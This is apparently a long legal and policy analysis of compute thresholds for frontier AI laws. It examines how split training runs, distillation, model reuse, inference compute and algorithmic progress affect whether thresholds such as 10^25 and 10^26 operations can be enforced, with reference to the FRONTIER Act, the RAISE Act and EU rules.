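- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

Cloud companies already collect much of the technical information. The main gap is reporting, which Seferis and Fist regard as more of a political problem than a technical one.

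In the first of the method's two stages, the cloud company checks each job against limits on its total operations, its speed, and the capacity of the connections between machines. If a job exceeds all three limits, or if the customer has declared it as training, the company classes it as training. A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 on the operations in a single job, so that the company can still detect the parts of a divided run.

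The second stage adds together a customer's suspicious jobs in different combinations. It combines jobs that run one after another, regardless of which company hosted them, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If any combination exceeds the legal threshold or an overall limit on speed, it marks the customer for inspection. Seferis and Fist say that disguising a training job should not help much, because a disguise can add activity to the job but cannot remove the computing that training needs.

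The method would flag the four runs of 3 × 10^25, since each is thirty times the suggested limit for a single job and together they exceed 10^26. But it would also flag a customer that trained four unrelated models of that size, because it does not check whether one job passed its weights to the next. It identifies customers with enough compute to have crossed the threshold, so an inspector must still find out whether they trained one model or four.

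Seferis and Fist did not measure error rates. They argue from their assumptions that the method would catch each kind of splitting they list, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs are not representative of frontier training. They accept more false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and expect the burden to be modest because so few companies can afford a frontier run.

That expectation looks optimistic. They would set the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,100 H100s. A customer that rented such a cluster for a single day would be marked for inspection, and far more companies can afford that than a frontier run.

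The method can also miss split runs. It covers one customer at a time, so nobody would add together the jobs of four firms with separate identities unless something else linked them. It also depends on records from cloud companies, but some of the largest developers own their data centres. Seferis and Fist say it clearly fails for parallel runs that can train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. They suggest that chips might then have to certify what work they have done, and cite an estimate that building this technology into AI hardware would take two to four years.

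In a criminal case, a flag from this system would be a reason to investigate, and might support a request for a warrant or a subpoena for the developer's logs. It could not prove that the developer had crossed the threshold, because the system has no known error rate and its design favours false alarms.

### Training across distant sites

Splitting a run in parallel used to be impractical at a large scale because the chips had to sit close together to exchange enormous amounts of data after every step. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe newer methods in which separate groups of chips work alone for longer between synchronisations, in some cases reducing communication by a factor of about 500. They conclude that parallel structuring has become significantly more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

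In 2024, soon after the veto of SB 1047, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that a rule requiring data centres to identify only customers above a compute threshold would show people exactly how to avoid it. The essay also acknowledged that nobody knew whether a developer could split a run between data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip.

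Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates work at several sites, from decentralised training, in which many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. A major reason for using several sites is that the largest runs need more than 100 megawatts of electricity, which one site may not be able to supply. A court therefore could not infer an intention to evade the law from the use of several sites alone. Distribution also does not reduce the number of operations a run needs, so a threshold that counts the whole run still applies, although the authorities have a harder time finding all the parts.

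In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists distributed training among the developments that could make compute thresholds ineffective and rates it as difficult to reverse. His possible responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the cluster size at which monitoring begins, and asking internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for suspicious transfers. Monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive and would cover many more chip owners, most of whom will never train a frontier model.

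Decentralised training creates a different legal problem. By 2025, start-ups had used it to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips spread across several continents, though these performed worse than conventional models of similar size. According to Kryś and colleagues, no project had yet removed every central point of control, but some aimed to. Prosecutors can still charge whoever coordinates such a run. If nobody coordinates it, each contributor supplies a small share of the compute that is lawful on its own, may not know the total, and may be unable to stop the run when it reaches the threshold.

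## Reaching the same capability with less counted compute: distillation, reuse and inference

Splitting a training run leaves the total number of operations unchanged, so an aggregation rule can in principle add the pieces up. Other techniques reduce the operations that go into a model, or move them to places where the law doesn't count them. A model built this way may be about as capable as one above the threshold, although its own training compute is well below it. Developers have good commercial reasons to use these techniques, so it is hard to write a law against using them for evasion.

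### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. A developer that owns the teacher can also record the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. The student learns more from these probabilities than from the answer alone, because they show which wrong answers were nearly right. An outside customer usually gets only text, though the text may include the teacher's reasoning.

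The teacher model's developer spent much of its compute finding patterns in raw text and making failed attempts at problems. The student model trains on the results. Training on a worked solution takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the same as training on any other text, so the student's total does not include the compute used to find the solution.

Two papers from 2025 indicate the size of the gain. In its paper on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model, testing both on a US school mathematics competition. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought the model to 47%, while training on R1's outputs brought it to about 73%. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), trained another 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model.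 Its score on the same competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they also made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, or less than a hundred-thousandth of the number used to train the original model. Both results come from a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, so they are weak evidence of general ability.

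### What the four techniques save

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models, model expansion and heavy inference compute. Their figures come from experiments that predate 2025, and they acknowledge that most of those experiments were not designed to measure savings in compute. Their proposals addressed the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's since-revoked executive order and the EU's 10^25 threshold.

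The executive order did not mention fine-tuning, so a developer could have argued that fine-tuning compute did not count. The FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and the EU rules now count that compute when the model's original developer does the fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this figure from the finding that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. Measured error varies by about 1% by chance, so they treat a 2% fall as the smallest clear improvement. A fall of that size takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

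Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would spare the tens of thousands of small adaptations of open models, but it would also be looser than the current texts. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with 1.3 × 10^25 would have used 1.03 × 10^26 in all, yet the fine-tuning would not count because it used only 14.4% of the original compute. Small amounts of fine-tuning can matter a great deal on particular tasks, as the 1,000-question experiment showed. They also cite a case in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute led to drastic improvement.

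Model reuse includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one learning the same task, and the new model may surpass the trained one. In reincarnation, a new model builds on what an earlier one learnt instead of starting from scratch. One kickstarted model needed nearly ten times fewer steps to match a model trained from scratch. With reincarnation, matching the earlier model took 10 to 15 times less compute, and surpassing it took 2 to 5 times less.

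In the most direct comparison Pistillo and Villalobos give for language models, distillation saves 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5. They nevertheless settle on a saving of up to tenfold, partly because some students are about ten times smaller than their teachers. That inference is weak, since a smaller student may also be less capable. To match a model trained with 10^26 operations, a developer would need 4 × 10^25 with a 60% saving, or 10^25 with a tenfold saving.

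Neither the executive order nor the AI Act addressed reuse. A developer might train an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or dividing the threshold by the expected compute saving whenever a developer reuses a model. A tenfold saving would lower the threshold to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. But large developers commonly train on some text written by earlier models, so a lower threshold for any use of distillation would apply to most of them. If the lower threshold applied only to heavy use, the statute would need a second figure to define heavy use.

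In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's weights into part of a larger network and then trains the larger one. Reported compute savings range from 20% to 76%. The top figure is for an image classifier, and the same study found savings of 39% and 60% for two small language models. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a US threshold of 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. At the higher threshold, a developer whose method saved only 20% would be covered for a model equivalent to one trained from scratch at about 6.3 × 10^25. The developer could be prosecuted for a model that would have been lawful if trained from scratch with more compute. A statute could instead use the actual saving in each case, but estimating it would require a comparison with a training run that nobody carried out, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree about the result.

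Developers can also get more capability from a model after training by using more compute for inference. A trained model often gives better results if it reasons at length, or produces many answers and selects the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, 10^5 to 10^6 times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the EU, UK and former US regimes covered inference. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 also count only training compute.

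Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. By their figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per request. If its developer raised that to 10^14, the model would be treated as if it had been trained with 10^26. They doubt that many developers would try this, because it makes every request more expensive.

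The extra compute for inference matters less when a model has few users. A model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses roughly 10^11 per token, or about 10^14 with heavy inference. A model trained with 10^26 operations uses about 10^12 per token. The smaller model with heavy inference saves 9.9 × 10^25 operations in training but uses about 10^14 more per token, so it uses less compute overall for the first 10^12 tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A popular chatbot could pass that point within days, while a company that kept the model for its own research might never reach it.

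The proposal would also make the crime depend on what happens after training. Users often choose how long a model runs, so the same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and a developer that had published its weights could not control this. A duty to test is easier to apply. The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025) bill, as passed, required developers' safety protocols to include tests of whether running a model with more computing resources could increase the risk of critical harm.

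### One student, three totals

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher model, 2 × 10^24 to generate outputs from it, and 5 × 10^24 to train a student model on those outputs. The student's compute total depends on which of these amounts the law counts.

| What counts | Total | EU threshold (10^25) | US threshold (10^26) | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 5 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Misses a student nearly as capable as its teacher |
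| Also generating the outputs | 7 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Treats identical students differently |
| Also training the teacher | 2.07 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Catches small firms that use open models |

The most natural reading of the US texts gives the first total. The European Commission's guidelines give the second if the outputs are private, because they count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher. None of the current laws gives the third.

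Adding the generation compute can put identical models on opposite sides of a threshold. A student trained with 9 × 10^24 operations on private outputs that took 2 × 10^24 operations to generate has a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU threshold. If the same outputs had been published before the student was trained on them, its total would be 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A company that buys outputs from someone else's model may also be unable to calculate the total, because it may not know how large that model is.

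In most cases, though, the generation compute is too small to matter. Generating 10 billion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter teacher takes about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of 10^26.

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would cover far too many models. A start-up might use 10^22 operations to train a general-purpose model on answers from an open model, as the licence allows. If the open model took 2 × 10^26, the start-up's total would also be just over 2 × 10^26, although it contributed only 0.005% of the compute. The start-up may not know how much compute the teacher took, because published weights do not reveal it. Recent web pages also contain a good deal of text written by large models, so a literal version of the rule could cover almost any new language model.

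A legislature could count the teacher's compute toward the student's total only when the same company, or companies under common control, trained both models. This rule would cover a company distilling its own undisclosed teacher, but not a start-up distilling another company's model. It would also miss a rival that distilled the teacher without permission.

### New York's distillation clause

The RAISE Act as passed instead counted a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also counted a model if its developer had produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model and the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The distillation test needed no combined total, and its $5 million floor would have protected the start-up.

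The student in the example would have been a borderline case. Pistillo and Villalobos use an estimate of about $100 million for 10^26 operations. At that rate, training the student would cost $5 million, exactly the floor. Generating the outputs would cost another $2 million, but the bill counted only the cost of the final training run.

The definition of distillation had several gaps. It covered only "supervised" techniques that use a larger model to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This excluded a student as large as its teacher, and probably also reinforcement learning in which the teacher grades the student's attempts. The teacher had to have used more than 10^26 operations, so a model distilled from the student was also exempt. Applying the definition would also have required judging whether two models' capabilities were similar, and a compute threshold is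 supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that trained only $5 million student models would have had to train about twenty before the duties applied to it. The clause would therefore have applied mainly to smaller models from companies that already trained very large ones.

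According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law dropped both the cost threshold and the distillation test. The amended text, New York State Senate's *RAISE Act*, replaced the whole article, including the duty to test models with more computing resources. The new definition follows California's, which counts only the compute used for the original training run and for the developer's modifications of "a preceding foundation model". Distillation trains a separate model and leaves the teacher unchanged, so the law no longer covers the student in the example. A developer could also cite the deletion of the distillation test as evidence that the legislature meant to leave distilled models out.

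### Modified and derived models in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. Section 8 of the U.S. House text addresses it only after the Secretary of Commerce has issued an emergency order against a particular frontier model. The order then extends to two further groups of models unless it provides otherwise.

- Modified models are those that someone makes by changing the named model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it, pruning it (removing some of its weights) or merging it with another model. It does not matter when this happened.
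- Derived models are those trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The order covers them only if someone developed them after the Secretary served it.

Suppose the Secretary issues an order against the teacher in the example a week after the company finished the student. The order does not cover the student as a derived model. The Secretary may add models to an order by name, but the power to suspend applies only to frontier models, and the student used too few operations (5 × 10^24) to be one. The company could therefore keep selling the student, however dangerous it was. If the company had instead made the student by pruning the teacher and then training what remained, the student would be a modified model and the order would cover it regardless of the date.

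A student model that is half trained when the order is served is a harder case, because "developed after service" could refer to the start or the end of training. Here too, serious ambiguity would favour the accused.

The Act doesn't define "in substantial part". It requires the Under Secretary to issue criteria for a "substantial modification", but not for this phrase. Muennighoff and colleagues' 1,000 examples were a tiny share of everything their model had learnt from, yet they nearly doubled its score. The model would not count as derived from its teacher if a court measured the volume of those examples, but it probably would, at least in mathematics, if the court measured their effect. A prison sentence should not depend on which test a court prefers. Congress could settle the matter by fixing a share of the training data or by making effect the test.

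The clause also extends the order to more models, but not to more people. An unrelated start-up or foreign competitor that trains on outputs it has already collected would have a derived model, but the order would not bind it unless it acted in concert with the original developer. The clause mainly stops the original developer and its partners from rebuilding a suspended model through a student model, which is sensible for an emergency order. It does not stop anyone from using distillation to stay below the threshold.

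### The 2026 distillation dispute

Unauthorized distillation is already common enough to cause a dispute between governments. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had widely distilled their models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar accusation in April and said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

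The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data acquired this way.

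If the accusation is right, the companies gained a large advantage with very little compute. Generating billions of tokens takes far fewer operations than training a frontier model, so a law that added those operations to the student model's total would rarely change whether the model crossed a threshold. The agencies did not report training compute for any of the student models, so their advisory does not establish that distillation kept any of them below a threshold they would otherwise have exceeded.

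The advisory also illustrates how hard it is to trace a student model to its teacher. The agencies said the companies spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, some of which automatically hide the user's identity, and used a grey market of intermediaries to get round geographic restrictions. An American developer may then see many apparently unrelated customers. Even with the developer's records, a prosecutor would have to prove that the outputs were used to train a particular model.

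The agencies' list of teacher models would cause difficulties in court. They said DeepSeek used the listed models to train V3 and R1, and dated R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but prosecutors would have to specify which ones in an indictment. The teacher models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs is quite different from breaking the terms of a closed service.

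Compute thresholds do not help against distillation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, US and UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking whether a developer avoided a threshold by distillation.

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, and said some of them had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears".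 The commerce ministry has a point about the technique, which the US agencies also call legitimate and useful. In Xinhua's account, however, the ministry did not address what any of the six companies had done.

Both governments treat distillation as a way to save money and catch up. The US agencies said it had shortened development times and reduced DeepSeek's compute and research costs. They did not allege that anyone wanted to avoid a legal threshold. Breaking a provider's terms of use may be unlawful for other reasons, but it is not evidence of intent to avoid a threshold.

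Cost is a less convincing explanation for distillation when a company trains a large teacher, keeps it secret and uses it for a single student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found that distillation generally beats ordinary training when the teacher already exists or will serve many students, up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. When a teacher has to be trained for only one student, ordinary training is usually the better use of compute. The company may still want a small model because it is cheaper to run, so a prosecutor would need evidence of why it chose distillation.

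## How algorithmic progress makes a fixed figure out of date

General improvements in training methods spread through the industry and lower the compute needed for a given capability even if nobody is trying to avoid a law, whereas distilling a model or reusing an old one requires a developer's decision. A threshold of 10^26 operations set in 2026 will therefore cover a different range of capabilities in 2029 than its drafters had in mind. Meanwhile, developers will train larger models as their budgets grow, and some models that nobody considers dangerous will pass the threshold.

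### The decay formula

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If that amount halves every H months, the compute needed after t months is

C(t) = C × 2^(−t/H)

where C is the compute needed at the start and H is the halving time. The exponent is the number of halvings so far.

Suppose a legislature wants to cover every model at least as capable as those that now take 10^26 operations to train. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, it will halve 4.5 times in 36 months, and the same capability will then take about 4.4 × 10^24 operations. If it halves every 16 months, it will halve 2.25 times in that period, and the same capability will take about 2.1 × 10^25.

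The two results differ by a factor of almost five, which is a serious problem for anyone setting a criminal limit. If the legislature assumes 8 months and the correct value is 16, by the end of the period developers will face prison for models that use about a fifth of the compute the dangerous capability requires. If it assumes 16 months and the correct value is 8, developers can lawfully use nearly five times as much compute as they need. Leaving the limit at 10^26 is worse still, because developers could then lawfully use about 5 times as much compute as they need if the correct value is 16 months, or 23 times as much if it is 8.

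Enforcement also gets harder. A thousand H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations but about four months to perform 4.4 × 10^24. Barnett points out that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. He thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research too. In the United States, a law that punished people for publishing better algorithms would face a First Amendment challenge.

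### Where the halving times come from

To estimate a halving time, researchers compare the compute that older and newer methods need for the same result. If a method from 2023 needed 8 × 10^24 operations and one from 2025 needs 10^24, the compute needed has fallen eightfold. That is three halvings in 24 months, so the halving time H is 8 months. Developers rarely train two generations of model to exactly the same level, so researchers have to infer one side of the comparison.

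The 16-month figure comes from OpenAI's Hernandez and Brown, who found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Ho and colleagues estimated the 8-month figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting an equation to more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. The equation separated the effects of model size, data and publication date, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months. Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they predate reasoning models and most current use of reinforcement learning.

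In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the 2024 estimate by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring the loss. Their experiments and a survey of other work accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, whereas the earlier estimate implied about 22,000-fold over the same period. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that they estimated a gain of about twofold from mixture-of-experts designs and less than 1.5-fold from five other well-known changes combined. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute.

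Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they give a reduction of roughly 44-fold in six years, which means the compute needed halved about every 13 months. But these models used a ten-millionth of the compute at the US threshold, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer material. They also think the main value of many changes to model design was to make very large runs possible, which an experiment at 10^19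 operations can't show.

The dependence on scale also affects how a company should calculate its own progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. At the 2025 scale, however, they might cut it by a factor of only 2.5.

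For a legal limit, the relevant estimate of algorithmic progress is one made at the scale of the capability the legislature wants to cover. An estimate from the largest training runs may exaggerate how fast a 10^26 limit goes out of date, and an estimate from tiny models may understate it. If savings shrink at smaller scales, the simple formula also becomes too pessimistic over time, because each halving of the required compute moves developers to a smaller scale, where new methods help less.

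| Basis of the estimate | Halving time | Compute after 36 months, from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of range in Barnett (60-fold a year) | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Lower end of range in Barnett (3-fold a year) | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Patel and Han, both savings combined | 13 months | 1.5 × 10^25 |
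| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast, because it implies that a capability now requiring 10^26 operations would cost about $1,100 in rented computing in 2029. A rate of 60-fold a year may describe a short burst of progress, or how fast trailing developers catch up with help from stronger models, but a legislature should not base a schedule of criminal limits on it. The remaining estimates still differ by a factor of about 30 after three years.

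### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress may have sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of the company's models. This measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines it as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives it 90% scores 0.11.

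In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of 17% a year after it. The fit left out an unreleased internal model.

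Dividing the old halving time by seven would be wrong, because the chart plots loss against release date and gives no training compute for any model. For this reason, Raschka would like to see it redrawn with compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI could have lowered the loss by using better methods, far more compute, or both, but only better methods would make a compute threshold out of date by letting models below it reach the capabilities it was meant to cover. The steep line is also based on less than a year of releases.

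The sharp bend in the chart could plausibly show one company catching up rather than a lasting acceleration. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using compute it already had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test sample was small and that the data may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the bend is a measurement error, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

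Mowshowitz also notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, which loss does not measure, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A legislator relying on loss alone would have concluded that a 10^26 threshold was going out of date very slowly, while reasoning models were making it obsolete.

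### Ordinary models above the line

The threshold also goes out of date because rising compute use brings companies well behind the frontier above it. Ansari notes that the EU's figure is static, while the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. If leading models now use about 10^27 operations, that trend puts the frontier at 10^25 in mid-2023. A company that always used a hundredth of the frontier's compute would be at 10^25 today and would pass 10^26 in about 20 months.

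The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed that figure by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that this threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

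Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and according to Ansari they advise raising the EU's figure to 10^26. That would exclude many ordinary models, but also any dangerous model that a developer had trained efficiently with, say, 4 × 10^25 operations. Lowering the figure would cover more dangerous models but also more ordinary ones, so no single figure can correct both errors. With an 8-month halving time, the compute needed to match today's 10^26 models falls to 4.4 × 10^24 in three years, while a frontier at 10^27 rises to 6.4 × 10^28 if it keeps doubling every six months. By then a large and growing range of models lies between the two, and compute alone does little to identify which of them are dangerous.

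### Sacks's objection to a 10^25 line

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft federal safety bill, which the company confirmed, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). On 17 October, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the bill's definition of frontier models as those trained above 10^25 operations. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

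David Sacks raised the point again on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed figure, and reports his argument that large laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones.

Anthropic's public replies did not address the figure. A spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies", TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company promised to revise the draft, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, attributes this to safety advocates who thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

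Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier and that more companies will cross it every year. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for now, since a training run of that size costs over $20 million at recent rental prices and most software companies don't train anything comparable.

A defender of the draft could also answer that the figure has to fall to keep covering the same capability. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, a model that takes 10^25 operations in December 2026 would have taken 10^26 in September 2024, when Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. A 10^25 line would then cover roughly what that bill's compute figure covered at the time. If the halving time is 16 months, the equivalent date is mid-2022, and the proposed line is much stricter than SB 1047 was. Sacks compares models with the current frontier, while the defender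 compares them with a fixed level of capability, and Congress would have to decide which standard its law should use.

### A trigger in dollars

Some drafters set the threshold in dollars instead of compute, as in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which has a trigger of $100 million. If an H100 rents for $3.38 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak, $100 million buys 29.6 million hours, or about 4.3 × 10^25 operations. At the same price, 10^25 operations cost about $23 million and 10^26 about $235 million.

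The advantage of a dollar threshold is that the same money buys more operations as hardware improves, so the amount of compute it allows rises automatically and small companies stay below it. But rental prices for H100s rose over the year to August 2026, so $100 million bought fewer operations at the end of that year than at the beginning, and the threshold tightened without any action by Congress.

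A run of 5 × 10^25 operations takes about 34.7 million H100-hours. If the price per hour rises from $2.50 to $3.38, the cost of training the same model rises from $87 million, which is below the trigger, to $117 million, which is above it. In a criminal case, the defence would ask whether the relevant price was the one on the day the developer signed the contract, the average during the run or the market price at the end, and what price applies to a company that owns its chips. SB 1047 addressed part of this by using average cloud prices as the developer reasonably assessed them, but such a rule replaces the actual cost with an estimate that experts can dispute.

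A dollar threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. A capability that takes 10^26 operations and $235 million today would cost less than $100 million in about 10 months if the compute it requires halves every 8 months, or in about 20 months if it halves every 16, even if rental prices stayed the same. Falling rental prices would shorten both periods. A dollar trigger therefore catches fewer ordinary models but starts missing dangerous ones sooner.

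### Hooker's case and the first-filter reply

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that fixed compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using other measures of risk alongside compute.

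One of her examples was Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from 2023, which the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed the following year. The comparison makes compute look like a worse measure of capability than it is. Falcon had about 22 times as many parameters, but it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the Llama model on about 15 trillion, so by the usual formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Falcon was also fairly inefficient for its date. Even so, many possible thresholds would have covered Falcon but not the better Llama model.

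In *Beyond FLOPs*, the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn make a similar case with newer designs. One of them, Google DeepMind's Griffin, performed about as well as comparable transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. The lawyers accept that the law needs bright lines and that a vague, multi-part test would discourage innovation. But they fear that developers will stop training just below a threshold and release models that further training would have made more reliable.

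The usual reply is that compute is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, proposed using it to identify models that deserve a closer look, and using later tests to decide what the developer must do. Erben and colleagues largely agree and call compute the best available proxy before deployment. For a reporting law, this is a good answer to Hooker because a false alarm does little harm.

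The reply holds in criminal law only if there is a second stage. The FRONTIER Act has one, the emergency order, so an out-of-date figure that covers too many models does limited harm there. The pause, as Sanders and Casar summarise it, has none, so the filter would be the whole definition of the crime. If about 200 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, at most a tenth of them would be among the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues consider worth singling out. Prosecutors would have to choose among developers who had all broken the same law, most of them with models that no regulator would have picked for review.

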